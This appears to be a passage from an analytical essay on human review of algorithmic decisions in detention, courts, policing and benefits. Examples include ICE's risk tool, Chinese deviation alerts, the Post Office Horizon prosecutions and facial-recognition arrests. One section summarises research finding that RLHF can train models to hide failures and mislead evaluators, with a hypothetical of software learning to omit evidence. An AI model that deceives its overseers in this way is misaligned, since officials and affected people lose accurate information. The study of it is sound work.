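Bail judges receive similar scores, but no supervisor can reverse them for being lenient. In one criminal court that Hausman cites, judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and more than half of recommendations to detain. In another, which Stevenson and Doleac studied, judges overrode 57 per cent of recommendations to divert an offender and 27 per cent of recommendations against diversion. ICE officers almost never overrode a recommendation to detain, and Hausman knows of no court where judges did the same. He suggests that the officers' lack of independence might explain the difference.

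Independence allows reviewers to override an algorithm, but their overrides can still be wrong. The economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang measured whether American bail judges' overrides improved on the algorithm. About nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining tenth did better, apparently because they made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked.

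An average over all judges would have hidden that minority. The finding also makes a blanket policy on overrides hard to defend. Discouraging every override would lose the minority's useful corrections, while encouraging them all would lead to more bad guesses from the other judges.

Some scores barely affect judges. When Kentucky made judges consider a risk score in bail cases, Megan Stevenson found only a small increase in release, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly varied whether the judge saw a risk assessment, and seeing it made little difference to decisions overall. Random assignment made the two groups of defendants comparable, as the sudden change did at ICE. But Hausman cites work by Albright in which changes to algorithmic recommendations had large effects on bail. Judges' responses to scores vary, so an authority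 can't assume that what it learns in one courthouse will hold in another.

Federal probation officers, who supervise people after prison, also tend to be stricter when they override a risk rating. Thomas Cohen and colleagues found that nearly all of the officers' overrides moved people into a higher risk group, yet those people reoffended at about the rate their original rating implied. The overrides therefore led to closer supervision without identifying who was more dangerous. Such evidence on stricter overrides is rare, and researchers could obtain it because the people were living in the community, where a new offence could come to light.

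### High agreement in Spain

Spanish police accept 95 per cent of VioGén's domestic violence ratings. Staff in Catalonia have likewise overridden only a few per cent of the ratings from RisCanvi, which estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending and informs decisions on leave and parole. Such low override rates don't by themselves prove rubber-stamping, though critics often cite them as proof.

If VioGén is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, the officers who use it could be correcting every error, but if it is wrong in 20 per cent, they could be correcting no more than a quarter. The acceptance rate is therefore of little use for judging their review without a separate estimate of the system's error rate.

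The outcomes are also hard to interpret. If VioGén rates a woman as being at high risk, the police protect her and she is not attacked, the rating may have been wrong or the protection may have worked. An audit that looks only at attacks on women with low ratings, or at crimes by released prisoners, finds errors of leniency but not of severity, so it would tend to push both systems towards higher ratings.

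The more informative test is to have other people investigate afresh a sample of cases in which officers accepted the rating, without seeing that rating. Rereading the questionnaire answers would not be enough, because if an officer recorded a frightened woman's answers wrongly, the rating and the record would contain the same error.

### When reviewers resisted wrong scores

The best evidence that reviewers can catch a system's errors comes from American child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers receive reports of possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to open an investigation. Software gives them a risk score for each report. For a time, a technical fault made some of these scores wrong, and the workers did not know.

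In a 2020 study, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues later worked out what the correct scores would have been, so they knew which of the displayed scores were wrong. Almost all other override records lack this information. Workers changed their behaviour once they had the tool, so they were not simply ignoring it. But they often resisted the wrong scores, and were less likely to follow them than the correct ones.

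The workers' other information probably explains much of this. They had the caller's account of what was happening to the child, and they could look up the family's history in the county's records. The fault affected the score but did not alter the allegation or erase those records, so most of the errors in the score did not carry over to the workers' other information. A worker who saw a low score beside a worrying call and a long history of reports had reason to doubt the score.

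The study shows that people can resist errors in a calculation, but it is weaker evidence that they can resist errors in the records they would use to check the calculation.

Information can't be the whole explanation either. ICE officers interviewed detainees face to face about children, illness and community ties, yet almost never released anyone the tool recommended detaining. Their information did have serious gaps. Amy Belsher, a lawyer for the New York plaintiffs, told The Intercept (2020) that detainees had no access to a lawyer at this stage, could not submit evidence and never saw the tool's ratings. But even complete information would not have helped much, because the office routinely kept low-risk people in detention.

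The two agencies also differed in the consequences an override had for the person making it. A call worker who ignored a wrong score was using the judgement that her job had always required. An ICE officer who ordered release had to justify the decision in writing, would probably see a supervisor reverse it, and risked being blamed if the person disappeared. No study has varied information and independence separately among real detention officers, so nobody can say how much each contributes to the gap.

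The comparison suggests that an agency citing its override rate should also show that its reviewers have evidence untainted by the system's mistakes and can act on it in the affected person's favor. Allegheny's call workers had a fair amount of such evidence and freedom to act on it. ICE recorded tens of thousands of overrides in eighteen months, but its officers used them mainly to refuse bond.

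## When the system monitors the reviewer

An ICE officer who ordered a release had to justify it in writing, and a supervisor could still overrule the order. Software makes this kind of supervision easier, because the program that shows an official a case can also log which documents she opens and how long she takes, require reasons for some decisions but not others, and measure her pace against a target. It can also send a *deviation alert*, an automatic warning to her or her manager that a decision differs from the system's expected result. If a man she releases then commits a crime, the log shows that she overruled the system.

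Each of these measures has a sensible purpose, but together they can discourage disagreement so strongly that an official approves a determination she believes is wrong.

### The cost of disagreeing

Suppose the detention officer has managed to speak to the detained man. She now thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that he would keep to his bail conditions, so the recommendation to detain him is probably wrong. She would feel 10 points of regret if she detained him needlessly, and the same if she released him and he absconded. If nothing else mattered, her expected regret would be 0.7 × 10 = 7 points for approving detention and 0.3 × 10 = 3 points for releasing him, so she would release him.

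Her workplace adds other costs. Whenever she overrides, she spends 2 points on writing reasons and explaining herself to her manager. If the man absconds after she overrides, the inquiry costs her 30. A needless detention would earn her a reprimand worth 20, but there is only a one in twenty chance that anyone finds out, so this adds 1 point on average. Her expected costs are now:

approve: 0.7 × (10 + 1) = 7.7

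release: 2 + 0.3 × (10 + 30) = 14

She approves the detention. If she did the same in 100 cases like this one, she would detain 70 people needlessly, whereas releasing all 100 would be a mistake in 30 cases.

More generally, let m be her regret at either mistake, k the cost of overriding, b the blame for a bad release, and a the average blame for a needless detention after allowing for the chance that nobody notices. She releases the man only if the probability that his detention is needless exceeds

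(k + m + b) ÷ (2m + b + a).

| Her situation | How sure she must be that the machine is wrong |
|---|---|
| No workplace costs | 50% |
| All the costs above | 82% |
| The same, but overriding takes no extra work | 78% |
| The same, but half the blame for a bad release | 75% |
| The same, but someone discovers half of needless detentions | 70% |
| The same, but someone discovers all of them | 60% |

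With these numbers, paperwork matters least, and discovering needless detentions would help more. But paperwork can decide the outcome when the officer is short of time. If she has thirty files and a daily target, and the burden of writing reasons exceeds 11 points, she will approve the detention even when she is certain it is wrong.

The values are invented, and few officials would do this arithmetic. But officials can reach the same conclusion by watching what happens to colleagues who override the system.

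Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, expected this kind of lopsidedness at ICE if the agency punishes officers more harshly for releasing the wrong person than for detaining the wrong person. They also expected it to shrink in busy offices, because writing an objection takes time. It did under the version of ICE's risk tool in use after the 2012 election, but under the version in use before the 2016 election, officers in busier offices leaned further towards detention. So time is probably not these officers' main concern when they decide whether to object.

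### The Home Office's accept and reject buttons

Caseworkers using the Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool must do more to reject a recommendation than to accept it. After a pilot in 2016, the Home Office added separate sets of rules for different kinds of enforcement, such as preparing removals or tracing people who have absconded. One set covers people who report regularly to the authorities. The Home Office told inspectors that the uses of this set would include "detention on reporting", meaning detaining people when they turn up for an appointment.

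Privacy International obtained redacted versions of the training manuals. A manager sets up a group of caseworkers, who receive the tool's recommendations. For each person, a caseworker can look at tabs on reporting, barriers to removal, harm, family and vulnerability. She then accepts the recommendation, rejects it or puts it on hold.

If she accepts the recommendation, she confirms it and gives no reasons. To reject it, she has to choose a reason from a menu. If her reason isn't there, she can select "reason not listed" and explain it in an optional box. In the manual on preparing removals, the Home Office also tells her to update its other databases after a rejection, so that the tool does not recommend the same person again. Managers can generate reports on everything staff have done in IPIC over the past week, month or six months.

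The manuals differ in how much checking they ask for.

| Manual | What staff should check before deciding | Time to change a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing removals | IPIC's information and the main casework databases | 5 days if accepted, 20 if rejected |
| Tracing people who have absconded | IPIC's information and the main casework databases | 5 days if accepted, 20 if rejected |
| Moving people to digital reporting | That the personal details are correct and the recommendation is appropriate | 5 days if accepted, 20 if rejected |
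| People who report to the authorities | No instructions | 5 days if accepted, 20 if rejected |
| Failed EU settlement cases | No instructions, except when changing an earlier decision | Until the next weekly batch |

The manual on people who report to the authorities appears to cover detention, yet it is one of the two manuals with the least guidance on review. The Home Office has separate policies on when it may detain someone, so this gap doesn't mean that officers detain people without any legal test. But a caseworker who relied on this manual alone would not learn what to check before accepting the system's recommendation.

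Privacy International argues in *Automating the hostile environment* that this design pushes staff to accept the system's recommendations. It asks what would stop officials with backlogs and demanding targets from rubber-stamping when accepting is so much less work. It also objects that staff have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

The difference in effort between accepting and rejecting a recommendation may be smaller than it looks. Choosing a reason from a menu takes a few seconds, and accepting can also create work. A caseworker who accepts a recommendation for digital reporting, for example, has to set the person up on that system herself. The Home Office also has a good reason to ask for explanations of rejections, because the explanations help it find faults in its rules and data.

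The missing reasons for acceptances are a more serious problem. If a caseworker wrongly accepts a recommendation against the namesake, nobody can later tell from the form whether she checked the appointments. She also has only a quarter as long to undo an acceptance as she has to undo a rejection, although the acceptance is the decision that can harm him.

In correspondence published in the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office said that a member of staff considers each recommendation, that it encourages staff to reject inappropriate ones, and that it has no targets for how many they accept or reject. It added that accepting a recommendation has no effect until staff enter the action in the main casework systems.

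That reply deals with pressure to reach a particular answer, but not with pressure to work quickly. An office can have no target for acceptances and still expect forty decisions a day. The Home Office could fairly easily test whether the form matters by requiring a randomly chosen half of its caseworkers to give reasons for both answers, then comparing how often the two halves reject similar cases.

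In a notice dated 11 November 2024, the ICO accepted the Home Office's explanation that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool and involves no profiling. Privacy International objects that the Home Office's own privacy assessment accepts that it does involve profiling. The ICO was ruling only on Privacy International's request for more of the manuals and the privacy assessment, and it treated the group's data protection arguments as largely irrelevant. It decided that the Home Office could keep the remaining passages secret because publishing them would be likely to harm immigration control. Its acceptance of the Home Office's description is therefore not a finding that caseworkers review recommendations properly.

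### Deviation alerts in Chinese courts

Chinese courts have gone further, because some of their systems respond while a judge is still drafting her decision. Jiajun Luo, a public law researcher at New York University, describes these systems in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, drawing on fieldwork and official documents. Luo reports that one provincial high court summed up the change as a move "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person".

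Suppose a judge is sentencing a man who stole to pay his daughter's hospital bill. Before she rules, she has to search for similar cases, which an algorithm selects. Internal court authorities, rather than the law, often define what counts as similar. The search returns cases of theft of about the same value, with sentences of around eighteen months, and she drafts a sentence of eight months. The system sends a deviation alert because her draft departs from earlier rulings, and she must justify the difference to the court's leadership before proceeding.

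The court leaders might well agree with her. But an eighteen-month sentence would not have required that conversation, so she has a reason to choose it even if she thinks it is too harsh. Luo describes this as a presumption against independent reasoning. The algorithm may also not have taken the man's daughter into account when it selected similar cases.

Luo describes required searches and deviation alerts as existing practice but gives no figures for how many courts use each. Only some platforms propose corrections to a draft, and software that writes whole judgments is still experimental, though Luo says its use is growing rapidly. Judges at one court in Jiangsu province, where software drafts judgments from templates, told Luo that it offered "multiple-choice justice". The official aims are efficiency, transparency and modern courts. These aims address a real problem, because Chinese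 courts handle millions of cases a year. Luo argues that the Communist Party also wants to limit judges' discretion, which it regards as a political risk.

Prosecutors in Shanghai have a system called "206", which covers criminal cases from pretrial detention to sentencing. The criminal procedure scholars Wu and Lin write in *When Algorithms Meet Justice* that it uses more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven him. It finds similar cases, recommends a sentence, and can suggest whether to detain the suspect. Shanghai is expected to use it in every criminal case, though Wu and Lin's figures document narrower use.

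According to figures from Shanghai's prosecution service reported in January 2026, cases with AI assistance took 23 per cent less time. Judges accepted 75.8 per cent of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support, compared with 65.6 per cent of those made without it. Wu and Lin also think that the system reduces arbitrary detention and makes sentences more consistent.

It is hard to tell how much of this improvement the software caused. Wu and Lin's summary doesn't give the number of cases or the method of comparison, and prosecutors may have used the system more in simple cases, which are quicker and less likely to cause disagreement between judge and prosecutor. The extra agreement would also be weak evidence of better sentencing if judges consult the same system. Suppose it suggests three years when the right sentence is two. The prosecutor recommends three, and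 the judge sees the same suggestion and agrees. The defendant serves an extra year, but the case appears in the statistics as a quick one with an accepted recommendation.

Wu and Lin found in their fieldwork that prosecutors who saw the system's recommendation first had great difficulty departing from it, even when the facts justified a different sentence. Officials could also use the system as an excuse, because it was unclear whether the software, its developer, the prosecutor or the judge was to blame for a mistake. This makes approval even safer for officials, who can deflect some of the blame if they follow a wrong recommendation but bear all of it if they depart from a correct one.

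The defendant can't easily correct the mistake either. Defence lawyers have no access to the system and often don't know that prosecutors are using it. But prosecutors may show a defendant its prediction when they negotiate a guilty plea, and he then has to decide whether to plead guilty using a number his lawyer can't check. Wu and Lin report that 87 per cent of Chinese criminal cases now go through the procedure that offers leniency for guilty pleas.

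### Officials under Xinjiang's policing platform

Police in Xinjiang, in western China, have used software to monitor officials under much more dangerous conditions. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines data about the region's residents, most of whom belong to Turkic Muslim minorities, and flags people as suspicious. For *China's Algorithms of Repression*, Human Rights Watch (2019) reverse-engineered the phone app that officials use to work with the platform.

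The app sends an official to investigate someone the platform has flagged, for instance because he used an unusual amount of electricity. The official asks him for an explanation and records whether he seems suspicious and whether the police should investigate further. Formally, this is a human review of the platform's decision to flag him, and the official can collect evidence that the platform did not have.

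But the app also scores officials on how well they complete their tasks, and their superiors use it to assign work and track their performance. Human Rights Watch found that officials were under great pressure to carry out the government's crackdown. Failing to do so could be dangerous, especially for officials from the minorities the crackdown targeted, because the authorities also detained officials they considered disloyal.

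In the earlier example, the official may lose her own freedom if she wrongly clears a neighbour, but she probably loses nothing if she wrongly reports him. She might knock on his door, learn that he had bought a heater, and still report him. The findings describe the app as it was several years ago, and its code can't show how often officials reported people they believed to be harmless. But they show that independent evidence helps little if a reviewer is afraid to use it.

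### When monitoring improves review

Monitoring can also protect people from reviewers. If a log shows that an officer approved 240 detentions in four hours, an average of one a minute, and never opened the medical records, her employer has good evidence of rubber-stamping. So does a detainee's lawyer who obtains the log. Some laws require systems to keep such records for this reason.

Records can also reveal corruption. If a judge gives unusually short sentences only to one lawyer's clients, a comparison with similar cases may be the first sign that somebody is paying her. A deviation alert cannot distinguish her from the judge who took account of the sick daughter, because both gave shorter sentences than the system predicted. The alert can only identify a case for a person to examine, and the outcome then depends on whether that person investigates the reasons or just wants fewer alerts.

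How well officials monitor a system also depends on what they are held accountable for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested this with students on a simulated flight task. They held some students accountable for their overall performance, others for the accuracy of their decisions, and others for narrower parts of the job, such as responding quickly. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer of the problems that the automated aid failed to announce, and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. Accountability for speed did not have this benefit.

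The students could improve because they had accurate gauges to check, and the researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure the students' accuracy. An agency that wants the same effect has to find out which determinations were wrong, for instance by planting test cases among the real ones. Counting minutes and overrides is much easier, so agencies are likely to hold officials accountable for speed and agreement with the system instead. A deviation alert makes this worse because the official learns from it, before she has finished deciding, which answer will satisfy her superiors.

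The students also had no reason to fear an honest mistake. In the officer's example, her threshold fell from 82 to 60 per cent once every needless detention was found, because careless approval could then hurt her too. It stayed above 50 because a bad release was still worse for her than a needless detention. An agency that wants accurate decisions would have to investigate both kinds of mistake and accept that a reasonable release can end badly.

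### What the system learns from its reviewers

Reviewers' decisions can also change the system they review. For instance, when IPIC caseworkers explain why they rejected a recommendation, the Home Office can use the explanation to correct a rule or a record. It gets no such information when a caseworker wrongly accepts one. If the caseworkers who see the most mistakes are too busy to reject them, the Home Office may conclude that its rules are working well.

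Objections had a larger effect on ICE's risk tool. Koulish and Calvo studied 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the tool. They argue that the Obama administration, which had introduced the tool to limit detention, kept adding, removing and reweighting risk factors to reduce objections from officers and supervisors.

Under both versions that Koulish and Calvo compared in detail, staff disagreed far more often with ratings of low security risk than with ratings of high risk.

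| Version of the tool | Objections to low-risk ratings | Objections to high-risk ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3, in use after the 2012 election | 32.6% | 17.8% |
| 6.3, in use before the 2016 election | 20.3% | 1.7% |

An agency that edits such a tool to reduce objections will tend to make it harsher. Suppose ICE had given high ratings to 100 people whom version 2.3 rated low. If staff had treated them like everyone else with a high rating, objections would have fallen from about 33 to about 18, even though nobody had become more dangerous. The number of low ratings fell sharply between 2012 and 2016, while the number of high ratings stayed roughly constant. Changes in whom ICE arrested could explain part of that decline, so the decline does not measure the effect of the editing.

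The edits would have made the tool more accurate if the officers had been right about the risk. Koulish and Calvo think much of the disagreement came from a preference for detention. They estimate that differences in the cases and circumstances account for 10.2 points of the 14.9-point gap under version 2.3, but only 8.7 points of the 18.6-point gap under version 6.3. They call the remainder punitive bias, but that label is too strong because the remainder would also include anything the officers knew about a person that the researchers' model left out.

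The timing of the objections is better evidence that they reflected more than risk. On Monday 26 September 2016, the ICE officers' union endorsed Donald Trump for president. In the 44 days around the endorsement, officers objected to 26 per cent of low security ratings. They objected to 43.5 per cent the day after it and 53.1 per cent the day after that. There were only about 115 such cases a day, so the daily rates would have varied somewhat anyway. But the people being rated are unlikely to have become so much more dangerous in two days. If an agency had adjusted its scoring to match those objections, it would have built the officers' politics into the tool.

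At ICE, people decided which objections deserved a change. Developers of AI systems often automate this step by training a model to produce whatever human evaluators approve of, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically what happens when the evaluators see only part of what the system did. Training then rewards the system for what the evaluators believe it did, which can differ from what it actually did. As a result, the system may hide its failures so that its work looks better than it is, or it may put effort into impressing the evaluators at the expense of the task.

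Suppose a company trains file-writing software on officers' approvals. Officers approve 90 per cent of detention files that leave out the detainee's letter and 60 per cent of those that include it. Training will push the software towards leaving the letter out, with each approval making the next file slightly less informative, although nobody asked for this and the officers would object if they knew.

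*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reports a related effect in an experiment where people had only a few minutes to check each answer. Training on human feedback made the model better at convincing them that its answers to reading questions and its computer programs were correct, but no better at the tasks. The evaluators also approved wrong answers more often than before the training. Neither study involved detention, and a public official may check more carefully than a paid participant. But an officer with thirty files has little more time than those evaluators had, and she usually sees even less of what the software left out.

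## When machine output becomes proof in arrests, prosecutions and penalties

Officials often pass on a system's determination after they approve it. Police can use it to get a warrant, prosecutors to bring a charge, and judges to set a sentence. Each may take the earlier approvals as a sign that somebody checked it. If nobody looked beyond the system's own records, all of the approvals depend on that single source.

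### How a false shortfall became a crime

The best-documented example comes from British post offices. Subpostmasters run local branches under contract, and from 1999 the Post Office had them keep their accounts on Horizon, a system built by Fujitsu. Horizon compared the cash and stock a branch should have held with what the subpostmaster declared. If the declared amount was lower, Horizon reported a shortfall, which the Post Office generally expected the subpostmaster to repay.

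Jo Hamilton ran a village shop in Hampshire where Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, showed unexplained shortfalls that grew to about £36,000. To keep trading, she signed accounts saying that the money was there. These false accounts gave the Post Office what looked like evidence of dishonesty separate from Horizon's figures, but she had signed them only because of those figures.

The Post Office's investigator reported that he could find no evidence of theft. The Post Office, which brought its own prosecutions, charged her with theft anyway. It dropped the charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting, but would not accept a plea that blamed the computer. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury examined Horizon's figures either.

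An accounting system can be right almost all the time and its reports of losses can still be poor evidence of theft, because investigators look mainly at the branches where it reports a loss. Suppose 14,000 branches file weekly accounts, and a fault creates a large false shortfall in one account in 10,000. That makes about 73 false shortfalls a year. If dishonest subpostmasters cause another 73, half the people under investigation are innocent.

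The Law Gazette reports that more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted between 1999 and 2015, though other accounts give that as the number prosecuted.

### The presumption that the computer was working

Unless there is evidence to the contrary, English criminal courts presume that a computer was operating correctly, which the Ministry of Justice sums up as "the computer is always right" in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

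Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone using a computer-produced document as evidence to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. They also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the document inaccurate. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section without a replacement. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office had wanted this change because prosecutions might fail on the section's technical requirements.

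The Commission reasoned, in part, that most computer errors are either obvious at once or come from someone entering the wrong data. But a false shortfall could appear without any data entry mistake, and on the subpostmaster's screen it looked the same as a shortfall caused by theft.

In theory a defendant can rebut the presumption quite easily, because she only has to show that the software *may* not have been working correctly, and the prosecution must then prove that it was. But the other side holds the error logs and transaction records she needs as evidence. According to a piece in Computer Weekly, this puts the burden on the people least able to meet it. *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, in the Solicitors Journal, points out that subpostmasters also lacked the computing and forensic accounting skills to find a fault.

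Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, went to trial in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers asked repeatedly for more of Horizon's records. Her expert witness could suggest ways the system might have failed, but he did not have the data to show that it had. A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution. Shortly before the trial, Fujitsu and Post Office staff had discussed a bug in a newer version of Horizon that corrupted some branches' accounts, but nobody told the defence. The jury convicted Misra, who was pregnant, and the judge sentenced her to fifteen months in prison.

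The proof came only after 555 former subpostmasters sued the Post Office together and obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors. In 2019 the High Court found that the early version of Horizon had not been remotely robust. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including Hamilton's and Misra's, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

Section 69 might not have saved the Horizon defendants, because a prosecutor who conceals a computer's faults can also assert that it works, and courts had made the section easy to satisfy. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were reliable because she knew how they worked. Another reason for doubt is that section 69 was still in force when the Post Office used Horizon's predecessor, Capture, in the 1990s. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that Capture's program was wrong and that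 it relied on corrupted floppy disks, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

### Reform in 2025 and 2026

The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption between January and April 2025. It proposed that any change apply only to evidence that software generates, such as accounting records or automated fraud detection. The present rule would still apply to text messages, photographs, breathalyser readings and data extracted from phones. In a press release, the ministry warned that making prosecutors prove that every device works could slow cases down. The academic group PROBabLE Futures (2025) proposed moving the burden to the prosecution, with three levels of scrutiny.

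In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment in the House of Lords that would have abolished the presumption that computer evidence is reliable. Courts would have had to be reasonably satisfied that such evidence was reliable before admitting it, unless nobody challenged it or nobody reasonably could. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, cited a letter from the minister on practice abroad. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He said these requirements had not stopped those countries' criminal courts from functioning.

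Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment because the minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked in the same debate how someone harmed by a computer fault could make their case without proper access to the system. Her question applies to the amendment too, because it would still have allowed an unchallenged printout as evidence. Giving the prosecution the burden of proof helps only if the defendant can see enough to raise a challenge.

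The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that the committee discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case and approved draft rules for consultation with the peers who had spoken. The drafts concern hearsay from computer systems, including section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. When a machine's statement depends on information from a person, section 129 requires proof that the information was accurate, but it expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set. Rules that enforce the section are therefore likely to address what people typed into a system like Horizon more than what the system did with it.

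The committee's next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, left the part on hearsay unchanged. Most of those amendments took effect on 5 October 2026, and the presumption is still the law.

### From a face match to an arrest

Many facial recognition cases would fall outside a stricter rule on computer evidence, because the prosecution may present a witness and never show the match to the court.

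In 2018 a man stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. State police ran a blurry still from the shop's security video through facial recognition software, which returned an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams as a possible match. They warned in their report that the result was only an investigative lead and did not justify an arrest, so a detective put the photograph in a line-up with five others. He showed the line-up to a security contractor who had seen the video but not the theft. She picked Williams, and the police got a warrant. In January 2020 they arrested him in front of his family and held him for about thirty hours.

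Like the software, the contractor had only the video and an old photograph to compare. Her choice added almost no evidence to the software's match, but it gave the police an identification made by a person.

A line-up held after a face search is weak evidence even when the witness saw the crime. The other people in it are there so that a witness who is guessing will usually pick someone who is not a suspect. But the software has chosen the suspect because he looks like the person in the image. Suppose the suspect has a 20 per cent chance of being guilty, and a witness picks a guilty suspect 60 per cent of the time.

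| The innocent suspect | Chance the witness picks him | Chance that a suspect she picks is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Looks no more like the culprit than the others do | 5% | 75% |
| Looks a lot like the culprit | 40% | 27% |

These numbers are invented, but they show how an honest witness who is fairly good with faces can still pick someone who is more likely innocent than guilty. The face-matching experiments suggest that an officer's second look would not solve the problem.

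By 2026, journalists and lawyers had documented at least a dozen wrongful arrests in the United States after facial recognition searches. In 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams for indecent exposure after a search produced his photograph and the victim picked him from a line-up. He was about eight inches taller than the man she had described, and his phone's location data put him miles away. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, used a match to identify Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee, as a bank fraud suspect. She spent more than five months in jail before her bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

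No one can calculate an error rate from these cases, because police forces rarely publish how many searches lead to arrests, and an innocent person who pleads guilty is unlikely to be counted. The cases do show that some forces did little checking. A *Washington Post* investigation in 2025 found fifteen police departments that had arrested people on a match with no independent evidence. Its reporters examined eight wrongful arrests and concluded that basic police work, such as checking an alibi or comparing tattoos, would have cleared most of the suspects.

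Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. Its police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a facial recognition result, or because of a line-up that directly follows one. They must have independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime before putting them in a line-up. The city also agreed to audit every case since 2017 in which its police used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the terms for four years.

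The settlement rightly requires independent evidence before a line-up, because a line-up can change what a witness remembers. Once she has picked a photograph, she may recognise the man in court from the photograph rather than from the crime. But the value of this check depends heavily on what counts as independent evidence. Phone records that put the suspect in the shop are strong evidence, while living in the same city is weak evidence because hundreds of thousands of people do. The settlement also binds only Detroit.

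### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency used its MIDAS system to accuse people of fraud without any witness. The findings were fully automated between October 2013 and August 2015, and the agency could then demand the benefits back and add a penalty of up to four times the amount.

Some of the false findings came from averaging earnings. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a thirteen-week quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight. MIDAS could spread the $6,500 evenly over the quarter, making it look as if she had earned $500 in each week she claimed benefits. An official who checked the employer's quarterly return would find the same $6,500 total. She would have payslips showing which weeks she had worked, but the official would not.

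The agency later reviewed 22,427 of these findings and reversed 20,965, an error rate of 93 per cent. The rate for findings with some human involvement was 44 per cent, so at first sight people more than halved the error rate. This is one of the few direct comparisons of a coercive system with and without people.

They may have done much less. The comparison assumes that the officials started with cases as bad as the ones MIDAS decided alone. If they did, then of every 1,000 people flagged, 930 were innocent and 70 guilty. To end with 44 per cent wrong, the officials would have had to clear 875 of the 930 while confirming all 70 guilty people. That is a catch rate of 94 per cent, which would be remarkable in an agency that still made so many false accusations. In general, if a share w of the flags were wrong to begin with and officials never cleared a guilty person, the share of wrong flags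 they caught is

1 − (0.44 ÷ 0.56) × (1 − w) ÷ w.

| Wrong flags among the cases officials saw | Share of those that officials caught |
|---|---|
| 93% | 94% |
| 70% | 66% |
| 50% | 21% |
| 44% | 0% |

The cases quite likely differed. An official may have become involved because the claimant had replied or an employer had sent more information, and such cases would be easier to get right whoever decided them. Without the error rate before officials reviewed their cases, the two figures can't show whether officials caught nearly every error or none. Human involvement was still nowhere near enough, since more than two in five of the people accused with an official's involvement had committed no fraud.

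### A secret score at sentencing

A court has advantages that Michigan's officials lacked, because the defendant is present with a lawyer. *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court case, tested how much that helps a defendant challenge a score whose workings are secret.

Prosecutors linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that rated him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the rating when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis appealed because the company treated its method as a trade secret, so neither he nor the judge could see how the program had weighed the facts.

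The court rejected his arguments. It reasoned that he could check the score's accuracy because the score came from public records and his own questionnaire answers, which he could correct. He had also complained that COMPAS based his score on the behaviour of a group. The court agreed that this would be a problem if the score determined the sentence, but the judge had considered other facts and said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. The court also accepted the program's use of sex as a factor because it made the predictions more accurate.

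The court ruled that judges in future cases may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. It also required every report with a score to warn the judge in writing that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies had raised concerns about racial disparities, and that the tool was not designed for sentencing.

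The weakest part of the reasoning is the assumption that checking the inputs is enough. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, checked his and found that an official had wrongly answered "yes" to a COMPAS question about whether he had notable disciplinary problems. The parole board still refused to release him. He could prove that the answer was false but not how much it had raised his score, because the weights were secret.

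The limits on use are also hard to apply. The court allowed judges to consult the score when deciding whether an offender could safely be supervised in the community, which is very close to deciding whether to imprison him. A judge who has already seen "high risk" can usually find independent reasons in the defendant's criminal record, although the same record was used to calculate the score. The warnings give a judge grounds to distrust the score but no guidance on how much to discount it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

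### Access to code and records

Some courts have since given defendants more access to information about the software used against them. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered access to the source code of TrueAllele, which calculates how likely a mixed DNA sample is to contain a particular person's DNA. The developer had cited trade secrecy, but the court said a protective order could keep the code confidential. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), the same court applied this reasoning to facial recognition. Witnesses had picked Francisco Arteaga from photographs after a search named him as a possible match, and the court held that he was entitled to information about the program, the database and how the analyst had used them. A California court had refused access to TrueAllele's code in 2015, so a defendant's rights can depend on where police arrest him.

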